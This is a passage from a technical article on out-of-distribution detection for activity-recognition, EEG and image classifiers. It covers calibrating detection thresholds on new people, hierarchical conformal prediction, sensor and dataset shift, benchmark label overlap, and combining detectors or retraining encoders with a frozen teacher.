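| USC-HAD | 69.7% | 57.7–81.0% | 46.2% |
| PAMAP | 77.1% | 55.8–90.0% | 53.1% |

On PAMAP, 90% of the labels are correct for one group of new people and 56% for another. A detector that flagged every new person would discard these correct labels, while one that accepted everyone would let through the errors, which make up the remaining 10% and 44%.

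Lu and colleagues' training method raised the average over all three datasets from 75.7% to 81.0%, but the hardest PAMAP group reached only 60.5%. These results are from 2022, but the 2025 survey cited at the start still reports such losses.

### More windows do not replace more people

A developer who wants to know how far new people will lie from the clusters has to measure it on several people. More windows from the same ones add little. Let ρ be the share of the variance that comes from differences between people. Then n people with m windows each are worth about

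n m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent windows for estimating an average. If people's offsets have a standard deviation of 2 and the windows of each person have one of 1, ρ is 4/5. Fifteen people with 10 windows each are worth 18.3 independent windows. Recording 1,000 windows from each raises that only to 18.7, whereas doubling the number of people doubles it. A 99% threshold depends on extremes instead of the average, so it needs still more people.

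The same limit applies to training. Bomatter and Gouk (2025), in *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, cite a result from learning theory for data with this two-level structure. The gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people shrinks roughly as

1/√n + 1/√(nm).

The first term does not contain m, so recording more segments per person does not reduce it. Ignoring constants, the two terms add up to 0.29 for 25 people with 5 segments each. Recording 500 segments from each of those people lowers the sum to 0.21, while recording 5 segments from each of 100 people lowers it to 0.14. The second term matters more when people differ little or when the network is insensitive to their differences.

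Bomatter and Gouk separately varied the number of people and the number of segments per person in three EEG tasks, each with over 1,000 people. When the task was to tell normal from abnormal recordings, adding segments per person didn't help substantially, while adding people helped even when the total number of segments stayed the same. The results were similar for dementia diagnosis. In sleep staging, however, data from 25 people with as many segments as possible worked as well as data from 400 people with 5 segments each.

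Part of this contrast may come from the labels. In the first two tasks each person has a single label, so more segments from one patient add no new example of the disease. Bomatter and Gouk point out that an EEG can be abnormal for many reasons, and a small group of patients covers only some of them. In sleep staging, one person supplies several classes. The same is true of activity recognition, so extra windows from the same person may help activity recognition on a phone more than the EEG results suggest. However, the large differences between groups in Lu and colleagues' data are a reason not to rely on this benefit.

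These experiments measured classification. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* tested detectors, using recordings with the wrong sampling rate as the unfamiliar data. It found that adding segments from more people generally improved the detectors more than adding the same number of segments from fewer people.

### Setting the threshold on held-out people

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold using data from people who took no part in training. In the example, a new person's windows vary around the nearest cluster with a variance of 2² + 1² = 5, so the 99% threshold is 2.58 × √5 = 5.76. Raising the threshold from 2.58 to 5.76 brings the average false-alarm rate for new people from 25% back to 1%.

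The new threshold makes the detector much weaker. If the old owner's running is centred 4 units from the walking cluster, the old threshold catches 92% of it, but the new one catches only 4%. AUROC understates this loss. For running, it falls only from 0.995 when the familiar windows come from the training people to 0.90 when they come from new people.

The 1% is also an average over people. The detector would still flag 22% of the windows from someone whose walk lies 5 units from the nearest cluster, but almost none from someone close to a cluster.

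Conformal prediction, the method behind the earlier quantile rule, needs a correction for grouped data, because windows from one person resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, solve this by weighting people instead of windows:

1. Score windows from K calibration people.
2. Give each person a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among their windows.
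3. Give the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an imaginary score of infinity, which stands for the new person.
4. Set the threshold at the lowest score for which the weights up to and including it add up to at least 1 − q, where q is the tolerated false-alarm rate.

Weighting each person equally stops someone who contributes many windows from setting the threshold alone. If one person supplies 900 windows and nine others supply 100 each, the first person supplies half of the pooled data but gets only a tenth of the weight.

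Lee and colleagues prove that a window from a new person stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − q. The proof requires that the new person comes from the same population as the calibration people and that the order of each person's windows carries no information.

Because of the infinite score, the threshold is finite only if 1/(K + 1) is at most q, so a 1% false-alarm rate requires at least 99 people. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score among all their windows. If a developer used all 15 people in RealWorld for calibration, leaving none for training, the lowest possible rate would be 1/16, or 6.25%.

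Even a higher target can produce a loose threshold. With 20 calibration people and a 5% target, a formula in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the 99.75% quantile of the weighted scores.

### Using a short recording from the new owner

The other remedy is to measure the new owner's offset. The new owner records a few minutes of each known activity, and the phone moves each cluster centre to the average of the new windows. If it averages m independent windows, later windows vary around the estimated centre with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/m). The original threshold of 2.58 then gives a false-alarm rate of 2.1% with 4 windows and 1.4% with 10. If the new owner's running is also centred 4 units from their own walking, the detector catches 91% of running windows when the centre is estimated from 10 windows,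 compared with 4% under the wider threshold.

This takes the owner's time and attention. Consecutive windows of one walk are not independent, so ten of them give less information than ten independent windows would. The labels also have to be right, because if the owner jogs during the walking session, the detector will accept jogging from then on. Setting a new 1% threshold from the recording, instead of only moving the centres, would take at least 99 windows, or more than eight minutes at five seconds each.

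A single session may not represent the person for long either. Lu and colleagues split one person's walking data into more than one distribution. This is weak evidence of change over time, because their algorithm always looks for at least two groups, but the effect of health that Ye and Wang describe makes such change plausible.

When the software has very few windows from a person, it can also use other people's data. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) compares using only a person's own data with estimating their average from both their data and everyone else's.

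Ye and Wang's method does not ask the new user for labels. It divides each activity into phases, such as raising the leg and putting the foot down, and maps an existing user's phases onto the new user's in the same order. It assumes that both people perform the same activities. If the new user runs but the existing user's data contains no running, the method may match the run to walking, and a detector could then miss the new activity.

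Training a network on one person's data also does not guarantee that it can detect new classes. Mulder and colleagues trained a separate network for each person, and these networks still performed mostly close to chance at detecting unseen actions.

Mallick and colleagues combine both remedies. Their method was built to predict numerical outcomes, but the same weighting can be applied to distances. Suppose the new owner has supplied 20 windows:

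1. Keep the calibration people who have more than 20 windows.
2. Pick one of them at random, pretend that the new owner will eventually have the same number of windows, and drop that person from the calibration set.
3. Use the first 10 windows from each remaining person, and from the new owner, to adjust the score to that person.
4. Give everyone equal total weight, divided among their other windows, and treat the new owner's missing windows as infinite scores.

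With 15 calibration people and 100 windows from each, the infinite scores have a total weight of 80/90 × 1/15, or 5.9%, only slightly below the 6.25% without any data from the new owner. But if the developer cuts every calibration recording to 21 windows, only one of the new owner's windows is missing, and the weight falls to 1/11 × 1/15, or 0.6%. A 1% threshold is then possible with 15 people instead of 99.

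That threshold would be the highest of only 164 scores, so it could vary a lot from one set of people to another. The guarantee also assumes that the 20 windows are independent and come from the same mix of activities as the owner's later behaviour, and neither is true of 20 consecutive windows of walking.

### Known classes with a new appearance

Image detectors face the same problem when a known class changes its appearance. A dog photographed in fog still belongs to the dog class, just as the new owner's walk still counts as walking. Standard benchmarks leave such images out of the familiar data. In the main ImageNet comparison in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026), the best of eight detectors on a ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 0.904. The familiar test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so this result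 doesn't measure how often the detector would reject a dog in fog.

Full-spectrum benchmarks count altered images of known classes as familiar. The overall AUROC is then an average of the AUROCs for ordinary and altered familiar images, weighted by the share of each. If a detector scores 0.90 with ordinary images and 0.50 with altered ones, and half of the familiar images are altered, its full-spectrum AUROC is 0.70. The full-spectrum AUROC can fall below 0.5 if the detector gives altered images higher novelty scores than new classes.

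This changes which results count as good. Guille-Escuret and colleagues' detector became more sensitive to corrupted photographs when it averaged Mahalanobis distance over all layers, but that sensitivity would be a defect on a full-spectrum benchmark.

The study that introduced ImageNet-OOD, the set of new classes used by Li and colleagues, found that detectors respond more to changes in appearance than to changes in class. When a benchmark's new classes also look different, a high score may therefore reflect the change in appearance more than the change in class.

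Some detectors are designed to ignore certain changes in appearance. Guglielmo and Masana's method sorts an input's features by size and replaces them with the average sorted values from familiar data, so only the order of the features affects the final score. If a more vigorous walk doubled every feature, the score would stay the same. On the ResNet-50, the method's AUROC of 0.866 was below the best detector's, but on a newer network, ConvNeXt-B, its AUROC of 0.849 was the highest of the eight detectors. Its value for new people depends on whether their offsets preserve the order of the features, which a developer would have to test.

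A full-spectrum test for the phone counts known activities by new people as in-distribution and running as out-of-distribution. Comparing its AUROC with the AUROC for familiar people shows how much of the detector's performance depends on the people being familiar.

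## When the data come from a new dataset or sensor

A manufacturer moves its activity recogniser from a phone to a wristband and records a trial with new volunteers. The latent-distance detector flags most of the windows. Any of six changes could have caused the flags: the motion sensor, its sampling rate, its place on the body, the software that filters the signal, the people or the list of activities.

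### The parts of a dataset shift

*HALO* (Ding, Zhang and Ouyang, 2026) trained one activity recogniser on ten public datasets and tested it on seven others. Sampling rates in these datasets range from 20 to 100 Hz, so a four-second window holds 80 to 400 samples per channel. If an encoder built for 200 samples at 50 Hz receives 200 samples at 100 Hz, it gets two seconds of movement instead of four, and a walk at two steps per second looks like a walk at one.

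The table lists the parts of such a shift and a way to test each one alone.

| Part | What changes on the wristband | How to change only this part |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The sensor's noise, offset and range | Strap the old and new devices together and record with both |
| Sampling rate | Samples per second | Resample familiar recordings in software |
| Placement | Wrist instead of pocket | Put two identical devices on one person |
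| Preprocessing | Filters, scaling, removal of gravity | Run familiar raw recordings through the new software |
| People | Stride, strength, habits | Give the old device to new people |
| Label set | New activities, or new names for old ones | Ask familiar people to perform the new activities with the old device |

Some systems remove part of the shift before it reaches the latent space. HALO rescales each channel of each short stretch of signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This cancels a constant offset or a difference in gain between two devices, which helps the classifier but prevents a detector on the same features from detecting either. The rescaling can also magnify other differences. When the wearer sits still, the signal is mostly sensor noise, and dividing by its small standard deviation makes that noise as large as the signal from walking.

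Even with this rescaling, HALO chose the correct activity from 87 possible labels only 42.0% of the time on five of the test datasets. On the other two, where the shift was most severe, all six models in the comparison failed without labelled examples.

### One score for the whole dataset

If three quarters of the wristband windows show known activities and one quarter show new ones, the AUROC for the whole trial is the average of the AUROCs for known and new activities, weighted by those shares. Very different detectors could therefore get the same overall AUROC.

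| Invented detector | AUROC, known activities | AUROC, new activities | AUROC, whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

A developer who wants to flag only new activities would choose B, although it also tends to score known activities recorded on the wristband as unusual. C would be useless here because it scores the new activities as slightly more familiar than the training data. Balditsyn and colleagues' score for HHAR also combines known and new activities.

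Separating known from new activities still leaves the other five parts mixed. *Active Domain Adaptation for mmWave-based HAR via Renyi Entropy-based Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), a study of activity recognition with millimetre-wave radar, goes further, with one test on new people, one on familiar people in a new room, and one on new people in a new room. Its test on a public radio dataset separates new people from new scenes less cleanly. The data from three new scenes come from three people each, and five of the nine scene-person combinations involve someone absent from training.

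Testing the parts one at a time isn't enough either, because their effects can cancel. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the detector flagged 92% of walking when a new person's offset was 4. A new sensor that shifts walking by +4 would have the same effect, and so would a new placement that shifts it by −4. Together, the two shifts return walking to its old cluster, and the detector flags almost none of it.

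### Which inputs are unfamiliar when labels overlap

Benchmarks often count every input from another dataset as OOD, which is wrong if the two datasets share classes. Ding and colleagues found "walking", "level walking", "walking on a flat surface" and "normal walk" used for the same activity in different collections. If a developer treats "level walking" as an unseen class, accepting an ordinary walk counts as an error. Suppose 40% of the windows labelled OOD are ordinary walking, indistinguishable from the training data, and the detector separates the other 60% perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 instead of 1, entirely because of the labels.

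Merging synonyms solves only part of the problem, because one dataset may use the label "sport" where another uses "rope skipping". A window labelled "sport" could then show either a known or an unknown activity.

Medical labels can overlap even when their names differ. Bomatter and Gouk used two clinical datasets in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*. In TUAB, neurologists labelled recordings from more than 2,300 people as normal or abnormal. CAUEEG covers 1,122 people, labelled as having normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. A person in TUAB could also have dementia, so a CAUEEG recording may not be out of distribution for a model trained on TUAB.

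The two best detectors separated the datasets with AUROCs of 0.703 and 0.740 when trained on CAUEEG, but neither reached 0.55 when trained on TUAB. The second result would be a failure if CAUEEG counted as OOD. Bomatter and Gouk point out that the results would also make sense if CAUEEG were a subset of what TUAB covers, in which case a good detector should accept it. The age ranges fit this explanation, since fewer than 2% of the people in the CAUEEG training data are under 50 and TUAB covers a wider range. However, the detectors' scores showed no clear trend with age, so something other than age probably separated the datasets.

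The problem also affects large benchmarks. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, covered 158 public time-series datasets. They trained a model on each in turn and treated the others as OOD, calling a dataset "near" if it contained the same kind of signal. Their definition requires the familiar and unfamiliar classes to be different, but some pairs appear to break this rule:

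- InsectEPGRegularTrain and InsectEPGSmallTrain have the same number of test series, the same length and the same number of classes. They seem to differ only in the amount of training data. They also seem to be the only datasets of their type, so each would make up the other's entire near-OOD test. The correct AUROC for such a pair is about 0.5.
- AllGestureWiimoteX, AllGestureWiimoteY and AllGestureWiimoteZ appear to contain the same hand gestures, measured along different axes of a game controller. Flagging one of them is right if the detector should notice a change of sensor axis, and wrong if it should notice only new gestures.

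With 158 datasets, a few such pairs will hardly change the overall average, but they can make the result for a single dataset meaningless.

### Foreign images and held-out classes

Testing with obviously foreign data avoids this ambiguity. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang and colleagues introduced Domain Bench, 11 image datasets that each cover one domain: butterflies, playing cards, colon tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each dataset, they held out a random third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this with five random selections. The foreign images came from eight other collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and chest X-rays.

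The table gives each detector's FPR@95, averaged over ten datasets. Yang and colleagues left out rocks as an outlier.

| Encoder | Score | Held-out classes accepted | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 65.4% | 43.0% |
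| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive loss | Nearest neighbour | 61.5% | 32.9% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive loss | Mahalanobis | 62.3% | 34.7% |
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |

The two nearest-neighbour results for DINOv2 provide the cleanest comparison because they use the same network and type of score. Fine-tuning on labels reduced the share of held-out classes accepted from 79.7% to 61.9%, which is still poor, but raised the share of foreign images accepted from 0.9% to 25.4%. One would expect this if training on a single domain removes information about that domain.

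DINOv2 might do well on foreign images only because its pretraining data contained similar ones, so Yang and colleagues tested it on two medical domains they consider new to it. With colon tissue as the familiar data, the frozen encoder accepted only 0.1% of chest X-rays. Its weakness on held-out classes also varied. On clothing, it accepted 66% of the held-out images, compared with 76% for Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned ResNet.

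On that ResNet, Mahalanobis distance accepted less than half as many foreign images as softmax confidence. Both scores use the same trained network, so its features must still contain information that separates many foreign images from familiar ones. The collapse is therefore partial, and some of softmax confidence's failures come from the score itself, not the features.

Collapse doesn't explain all the remaining failures. With the fine-tuned ResNet, Mahalanobis distance accepted 3.8% of foreign images when the familiar data were kidney tissue, 52.1% when they were food and 44.2% when they were rocks. Yet in the earlier measurements of collapse, rocks had by far the highest effective rank and kidney tissue had one of the lowest. The failures with rocks are more likely due to the variety of the dataset, which includes close-ups, landscapes and what appears to be a marble countertop. The region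 that counts as familiar may therefore be large enough to include many foreign images.

#### The 53% figure for handwritten digits

The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* reports an FPR@95 of 53% for models trained on medical images and tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the detailed results, however, 53.0% is the average over all eight foreign datasets for softmax confidence on colon tissue, and the figure for MNIST alone is 38.2%. Accepting more than a third of the digits as colon tissue is still a serious failure. Across the eight datasets, the rate varies widely, from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures.

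The chest X-ray results also weaken Yang and colleagues' claim that collapse affects nearby domains. They cite the 41.0% of chest X-rays that ReAct, a detector that limits unusually large activations before computing a score, accepted as colon tissue. Softmax confidence on the same network accepted only 3.3%, so the 41.0% is evidence against ReAct more than against the encoder.

Domain Bench measures how detectors handle extreme differences, such as that between a handwritten digit and a satellite image. A change of sensor can be much subtler, since a wristband's recording of walking has much in common with a phone's. Failure on the digits reveals an obvious defect, but a detector that catches them might still miss data from a new sensor.

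### Changing one property of a brain recording

Bomatter and Gouk isolated smaller differences by altering the EEG recordings themselves. Each altered recording has an original from the same person with the same label, so only the alteration can explain a difference in score. The originals have 19 channels sampled at 100 Hz. The five changes, each with three settings, were:

- resampling to 125, 150 or 200 Hz, while the model still expects 100 Hz
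- shuffling 10%, 50% or all of the channels, as if someone had plugged in the electrodes wrongly
- changing the reference, the voltage against which the channels are measured
- high-pass filtering, which removes slow activity
- low-pass filtering, which removes fast activity

They trained a classifier with labels and, separately, a generative model that learns the distribution of the recordings without labels. The table gives AUROCs on TUAB for the strongest setting of each change. The settings for the reference have no natural order, so for that change the table shows the switch to a single electrode at the top of the head.

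| Change | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Log-likelihood | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at 200 Hz | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.989 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.942 |
| New reference | 0.517 | 0.435 | 0.851 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| High-pass at 8 Hz | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.872 |
| Low-pass at 15 Hz | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.990 |

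The first three scores come from the classifier and the last two from the generative model. Softmax confidence and energy stayed mostly near chance, even when the change seriously reduced the classifier's accuracy. In a test set where half the recordings had the wrong sampling rate, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the altered half, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the classifier tended to be more confident about the altered recordings than about the originals, as the AUROC of 0.383 shows.

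Signal in the Noise, the best detector in the earlier test on new people, was also the best on TUAB at every setting. It did worst on small changes, scoring 0.604 for a high-pass filter at 2 Hz and 0.754 for swapping only two channels. It also needs a second network, which Bomatter and Gouk trained for a million steps, compared with 50,000 for the classifier. Each score takes 100 steps of computation, which may be too slow for a phone that scores every window.

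A generative model doesn't guarantee good detection. The log-likelihood score flags recordings to which the model assigns low probability, but smooth signals get high probabilities. The score's AUROC for low-pass filtering was 0.016, which means that filtered recordings almost always got higher probabilities than unaltered ones. Among the unaltered recordings, those with completely flat channels got the highest probabilities.

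Mahalanobis distance detected the new reference much better than softmax confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.851 against 0.517. The difference was larger on CAUEEG, where the AUROCs were 0.925 and 0.281. As on Domain Bench, the features contained information about the shift that softmax confidence did not capture. For low-pass filtering, however, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance stayed between 0.50 and 0.54 at every setting on both datasets. Signal in the Noise detected the filtering, so the signal had changed, and either the encoder or the distance score lost the difference.

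A detector's failure to flag filtered recordings may not always matter. On CAUEEG, low-pass filtering affected diagnosis less than some other changes did. If the detector is meant to catch the classifier's errors, it is right to ignore a filter that doesn't cause any.

### How a filter can move inputs towards the centre

Mahalanobis distance performed worst on high-pass filtering. Its AUROC fell as the filter became stronger, to 0.285 on TUAB and 0.153 on CAUEEG, so it rated the most heavily filtered recordings as the most familiar. Bomatter and Gouk do not explain this, but the geometry of the latent space may be the cause.

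In a space with many dimensions, hardly any familiar points lie near the centre of their class. With 64 Gaussian features, the number of filters in each layer of their classifier, the squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar points averages 64, and 99% of them score between 39 and 97. A point exactly at the class mean scores 0, which no familiar recording would, yet the detector treats it as the most familiar input possible.

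A filter can push recordings into this empty middle. Suppose the values of some features depend on the strength of the slow waves in each recording. After a filter removes the slow waves, those features take nearly the same value in every recording. If that value is close to a class mean, every distance shrinks. Slow waves are a common sign of an abnormal EEG, so the filtered recordings may all gather near the centre of the normal class. If the shared value were far from every class mean, the distances would grow instead and the detector would work.

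A small shrinkage is enough to push the AUROC below 0.5. If the filter moves every point 5% closer to its class mean, squared distances fall by about 10% and the AUROC is 0.34. This is close to the 0.348 that Mahalanobis distance reached on TUAB with the mildest high-pass filter. Moving points 20% closer lowers the AUROC to 0.04. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so the true shrinkage may have been different. A developer could test this explanation by comparing the mean and spread of each feature before and after filtering.

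One remedy is to flag inputs that are too close as well as those that are too far away. With limits of 39 and 97, a detector still raises false alarms on 1% of familiar inputs but catches 39% of the points that moved 20% closer, whereas an upper limit alone would catch almost none. The two limits catch only 2% of points that moved 5% closer.

The generative model's results show the same pattern. Typicality measures how far a recording's log-likelihood is, in either direction, from the average for familiar recordings. For the strongest low-pass filter, the AUROC was 0.016 with log-likelihood and 0.975 with typicality. Typicality reached only 0.546 for the strongest high-pass filter, where the log-likelihood had moved less.

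### Evidence from other time series

Lunardi and colleagues found a similar contrast between detection scores on a much wider range of signals. For ordinary classifiers, softmax confidence separated near-OOD datasets from familiar ones with average AUROCs of 0.545 on single-channel data and 0.552 on multichannel data, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.919 and 0.876. On one group of multichannel audio data, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.148 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.999.

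Part of the success of Mahalanobis distance may come from how the data were prepared. Each model accepts only one length and one number of channels, so every series from another dataset was stretched or compressed to fit. Extra channels were dropped, and missing ones were filled with copies of existing channels. Stretching a series from 150 samples to 500 puts straight lines between the original points, and copied channels are identical. A detector could flag a series because of these traces, even if it captures nothing about the unfamiliar movement. To measure the effect of stretching, a developer could compress familiar series to 150 samples, stretch them back to 500 and see how many the detector flags.

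Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *TS-OOD*, avoided the problem by taking the familiar and unfamiliar classes from the same dataset. They argue that classes from another dataset make the test too easy, since an EEG sensor and a heart monitor produce obviously different signals. Lunardi and colleagues object that splitting one dataset assumes identical sensors and so leaves out the shifts that occur in practice. For the wristband, splitting by class measures whether the detector can find a new activity, while changing the dataset measures whether it responds to any difference in the new recordings.

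Gungor and colleagues trained three types of network on half of the classes in 13 multichannel datasets and tested whether detectors flagged the other half. Most established detectors gave unreliable results, but versions of deep feature modelling did better on all three types of network. One version finds the main directions of each class's features, rebuilds a new input's features from those directions alone, and uses the error as the score.

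This detector also depended heavily on the encoder. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.885 for deep feature modelling, 0.690 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.491 for softmax confidence. In the brain–computer interface study, by contrast, the DDU and DUQ scores showed no clear relationship with classification. Some training sets in *TS-OOD* were tiny. The handwriting dataset has 150 training examples for 26 classes, so training on half the classes leaves about 75 examples, or fewer than six per class. With so little data, a detector may miss new classes only because the encoder never learned the known ones well.

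## Combining detectors and retraining the encoder

A detector that accepts lift rides as standing and one that flags every new owner need opposite corrections, so one adjustment rarely fixes both. Some repairs keep the encoder unchanged and add more tests alongside the first. Others retrain the encoder so that its features respond to more or fewer changes in the input.

### Three tests in a row

The cascade of Balditsyn and colleagues tests each window using reconstruction error, then latent distance, then Monte Carlo dropout. A window that exceeds any threshold gets a red flag and skips the remaining tests. A window that passes all three gets a green flag.

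The cascade helped most on HHAR, the unseen dataset, where it raised uncertainty accuracy from 70.29% for latent distance alone to 80.25%. The other two tests therefore caught errors that distance had missed on at least about a tenth of the windows. This doesn't prove that the cascade is a good detector, because if the classifier labelled only 20% of HHAR correctly, a detector that flagged every window would also score 80%.

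For running, the cascade flagged 78.52% of windows, only slightly more than the 77.00% that reconstruction flagged alone. Reconstruction missed 23% of the windows, distance 30% and dropout 79%. If these misses were independent, all three tests together would miss about 5%, but the cascade missed 21%. The tests therefore fail on largely the same windows, perhaps because all three depend on the same encoder.

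The cascade did worse than dropout alone on the new person (71.39% against 73.87%) and on familiar data (78.66% against 80.57%). On familiar data, the two added tests must have flagged at least 1.9% of windows that the classifier had labelled correctly and dropout had accepted.

This is the expected cost of combining tests. Three tests that each flag 1% of familiar windows flag between 1% and 3% together, depending on how much they overlap. At one window every five seconds, that means 7 to 22 false alarms an hour. A developer can keep the total below 1% by giving each test a third of the allowance, which takes at least 299 calibration windows. A less wasteful method is to calibrate the combination:

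1. For each calibration window, compute a p-value for each test.
2. Keep the smallest of the three.
3. Set the threshold so that 1% of these smallest values fall below it.

In the published comparison, the cascade had this looser overall threshold, which could have inflated its gain. The looser threshold probably doesn't explain the result on HHAR, because Balditsyn and colleagues report that moving the thresholds had little effect there.

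The tests could also be run in a better order. Any one test can raise a red flag, so the order affects only the time taken, not the result. The distance test takes 2.8 seconds per 10,000 windows, while reconstruction takes 226 seconds. Putting distance first would cut the time for 10,000 windows of running from about 310 seconds to about 155. Familiar windows pass nearly every test, so they would still take about 0.06 seconds each on the study's graphics processor.

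### Checking the domain before the class

The domain filter in *Domain Feature Collapse* uses two encoders, because fine-tuning had made one encoder better at separating classes and worse at recognising foreign images. Yang and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Run the training images through a frozen DINOv2 encoder and store the features.
2. Measure each image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, and set a threshold that 99% of the training images pass.
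3. Flag any new image beyond the threshold as foreign.
4. Score the remaining images with an ordinary detector on the fine-tuned classifier's features.

The filter acts as a veto. Averaging the two detectors' scores would be simpler, but on the shift that one detector handles well, the other's score would weaken the result. The table gives average FPR@95 over ten datasets, before and after adding the filter.

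| Classifier | Second detector | Held-out classes | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Nearest neighbour | 64.4% → 64.3% | 25.8% → 2.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ReAct | 71.9% → 72.3% | 47.7% → 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 59.9% → 60.0% | 16.2% → 11.8% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Nearest neighbour | 61.9% → 65.2% | 25.4% → 3.2% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Mahalanobis | 62.5% → 62.1% | 18.5% → 2.9% |

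The filter nearly removes the failure on foreign images and does not help with new classes, as expected from its design. The 11.8% for Mahalanobis distance on the ResNet is odd, because the same filter runs before every detector and an image it rejects should stay rejected whichever score follows. The software may give rejected images a fixed high score that some familiar images' Mahalanobis distances exceed.

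On the varied collection of rock photographs, the filter lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR@95 only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The main problem was the 99% threshold, not the frozen features, since nearest-neighbour distance on those features alone had an FPR@95 of 6.6%. A few odd training images, such as the marble countertop, raised the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue and 1.08 for food. Letting 98% of the training images pass instead lowered the FPR@95 from 52.5% to 27.9%, but doubled the minimum false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. Removing the odd images from the training set might lower the FPR@95 as much without the extra false alarms.

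The filter also needs to run a second network for every prediction. For a phone, that network would have to be trained on recordings from many people and devices. Yang and colleagues assume that no familiar input comes from outside the domain, but a new owner could break this assumption. If the encoder preserves the details of a stride, the filter might reject the new owner's walk as foreign before it reaches the activity classifier.

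### Teaching the classifier what the frozen encoder knows

Teacher-guided training avoids the second network by transferring some of its information into the classifier's own encoder. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues use a frozen DINOv2 as the teacher and train the student in four steps:

1. Compute the teacher's features u(x) for each training image, their overall mean μ, and the mean of each class.
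2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. The remainder is the residual, r(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ), where P projects onto those directions.
3. Attach a small extra network h to the student's features z, and train it to predict the direction of the residual while the student learns the labels.
4. Discard the teacher and h, then fit an ordinary detector to the student's features.

The training loss is

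L = cross-entropy + λ × average of [1 − cos(h(z), r(x))],

with λ = 1 in the main experiments. Suppose a teacher for phone data describes each window with two numbers, and the means for sitting and walking are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A walking window at (1.2, 0.7) then has the residual (0, 0.7). The second number doesn't help to tell sitting from walking, but it may reflect the device or the pocket, and the student now has a reason to keep it.

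The table gives results for a ResNet-50, averaged over eight datasets. This paper defines FPR@95 as the share of familiar images the detector flags when it flags 95% of unfamiliar ones. ViM combines the logits with the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions. NCI and SCALE are two other scores.

| Score | Held-out classes | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 70.1% → 59.1% | 25.6% → 13.9% |
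| ViM | 70.1% → 60.7% | 26.4% → 15.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 70.3% → 68.4% | 35.0% → 22.7% |
| NCI | 76.5% → 71.3% | 44.8% → 28.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 73.0% → 66.7% | 51.3% → 42.2% |
| Energy | 73.9% → 67.5% | 52.7% → 41.7% |
| ReAct | 73.0% → 71.5% | 51.9% → 37.6% |
| SCALE | 74.7% → 69.5% | 55.5% → 41.9% |

Every score improved on both kinds of shift, which the domain filter did not achieve. The geometry also changed, with effective rank rising from 5.2 to 12.1 for colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 for yoga poses. Still, a detector that flags 59% of familiar images to catch most new classes is of little use, and Yang and colleagues call that problem largely unsolved. On foreign images, the student's 13.9% is also far above the 1.1% the teacher reached alone. A developer who can use a second network at run time will probably do better with the filter.

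The method works less well when the student resembles the teacher. With a DINOv2 student, Mahalanobis distance improved only from 22.3% to 21.5% on foreign images, perhaps because the student started from the same weights as the teacher and had little to learn from it. Classification accuracy mostly stayed within 0.1 points or improved, but it fell by 4.1 points on yoga. On the satellite images, the best λ also differed between scores, which is awkward because tuning λ for detection requires examples of unfamiliar data.

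The same paper tested another training method, supervised contrastive learning, but it raised the Mahalanobis detector's error on foreign images from 25.6% to 32.0%.

### Withholding an answer for two reasons

Both repairs so far are meant to detect unfamiliar data. To avoid wrong answers, the system also has to catch familiar inputs that the classifier is likely to misclassify. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* combines two tests to catch both kinds of input in hospital EEGs, which the classifier labels as normal or abnormal.

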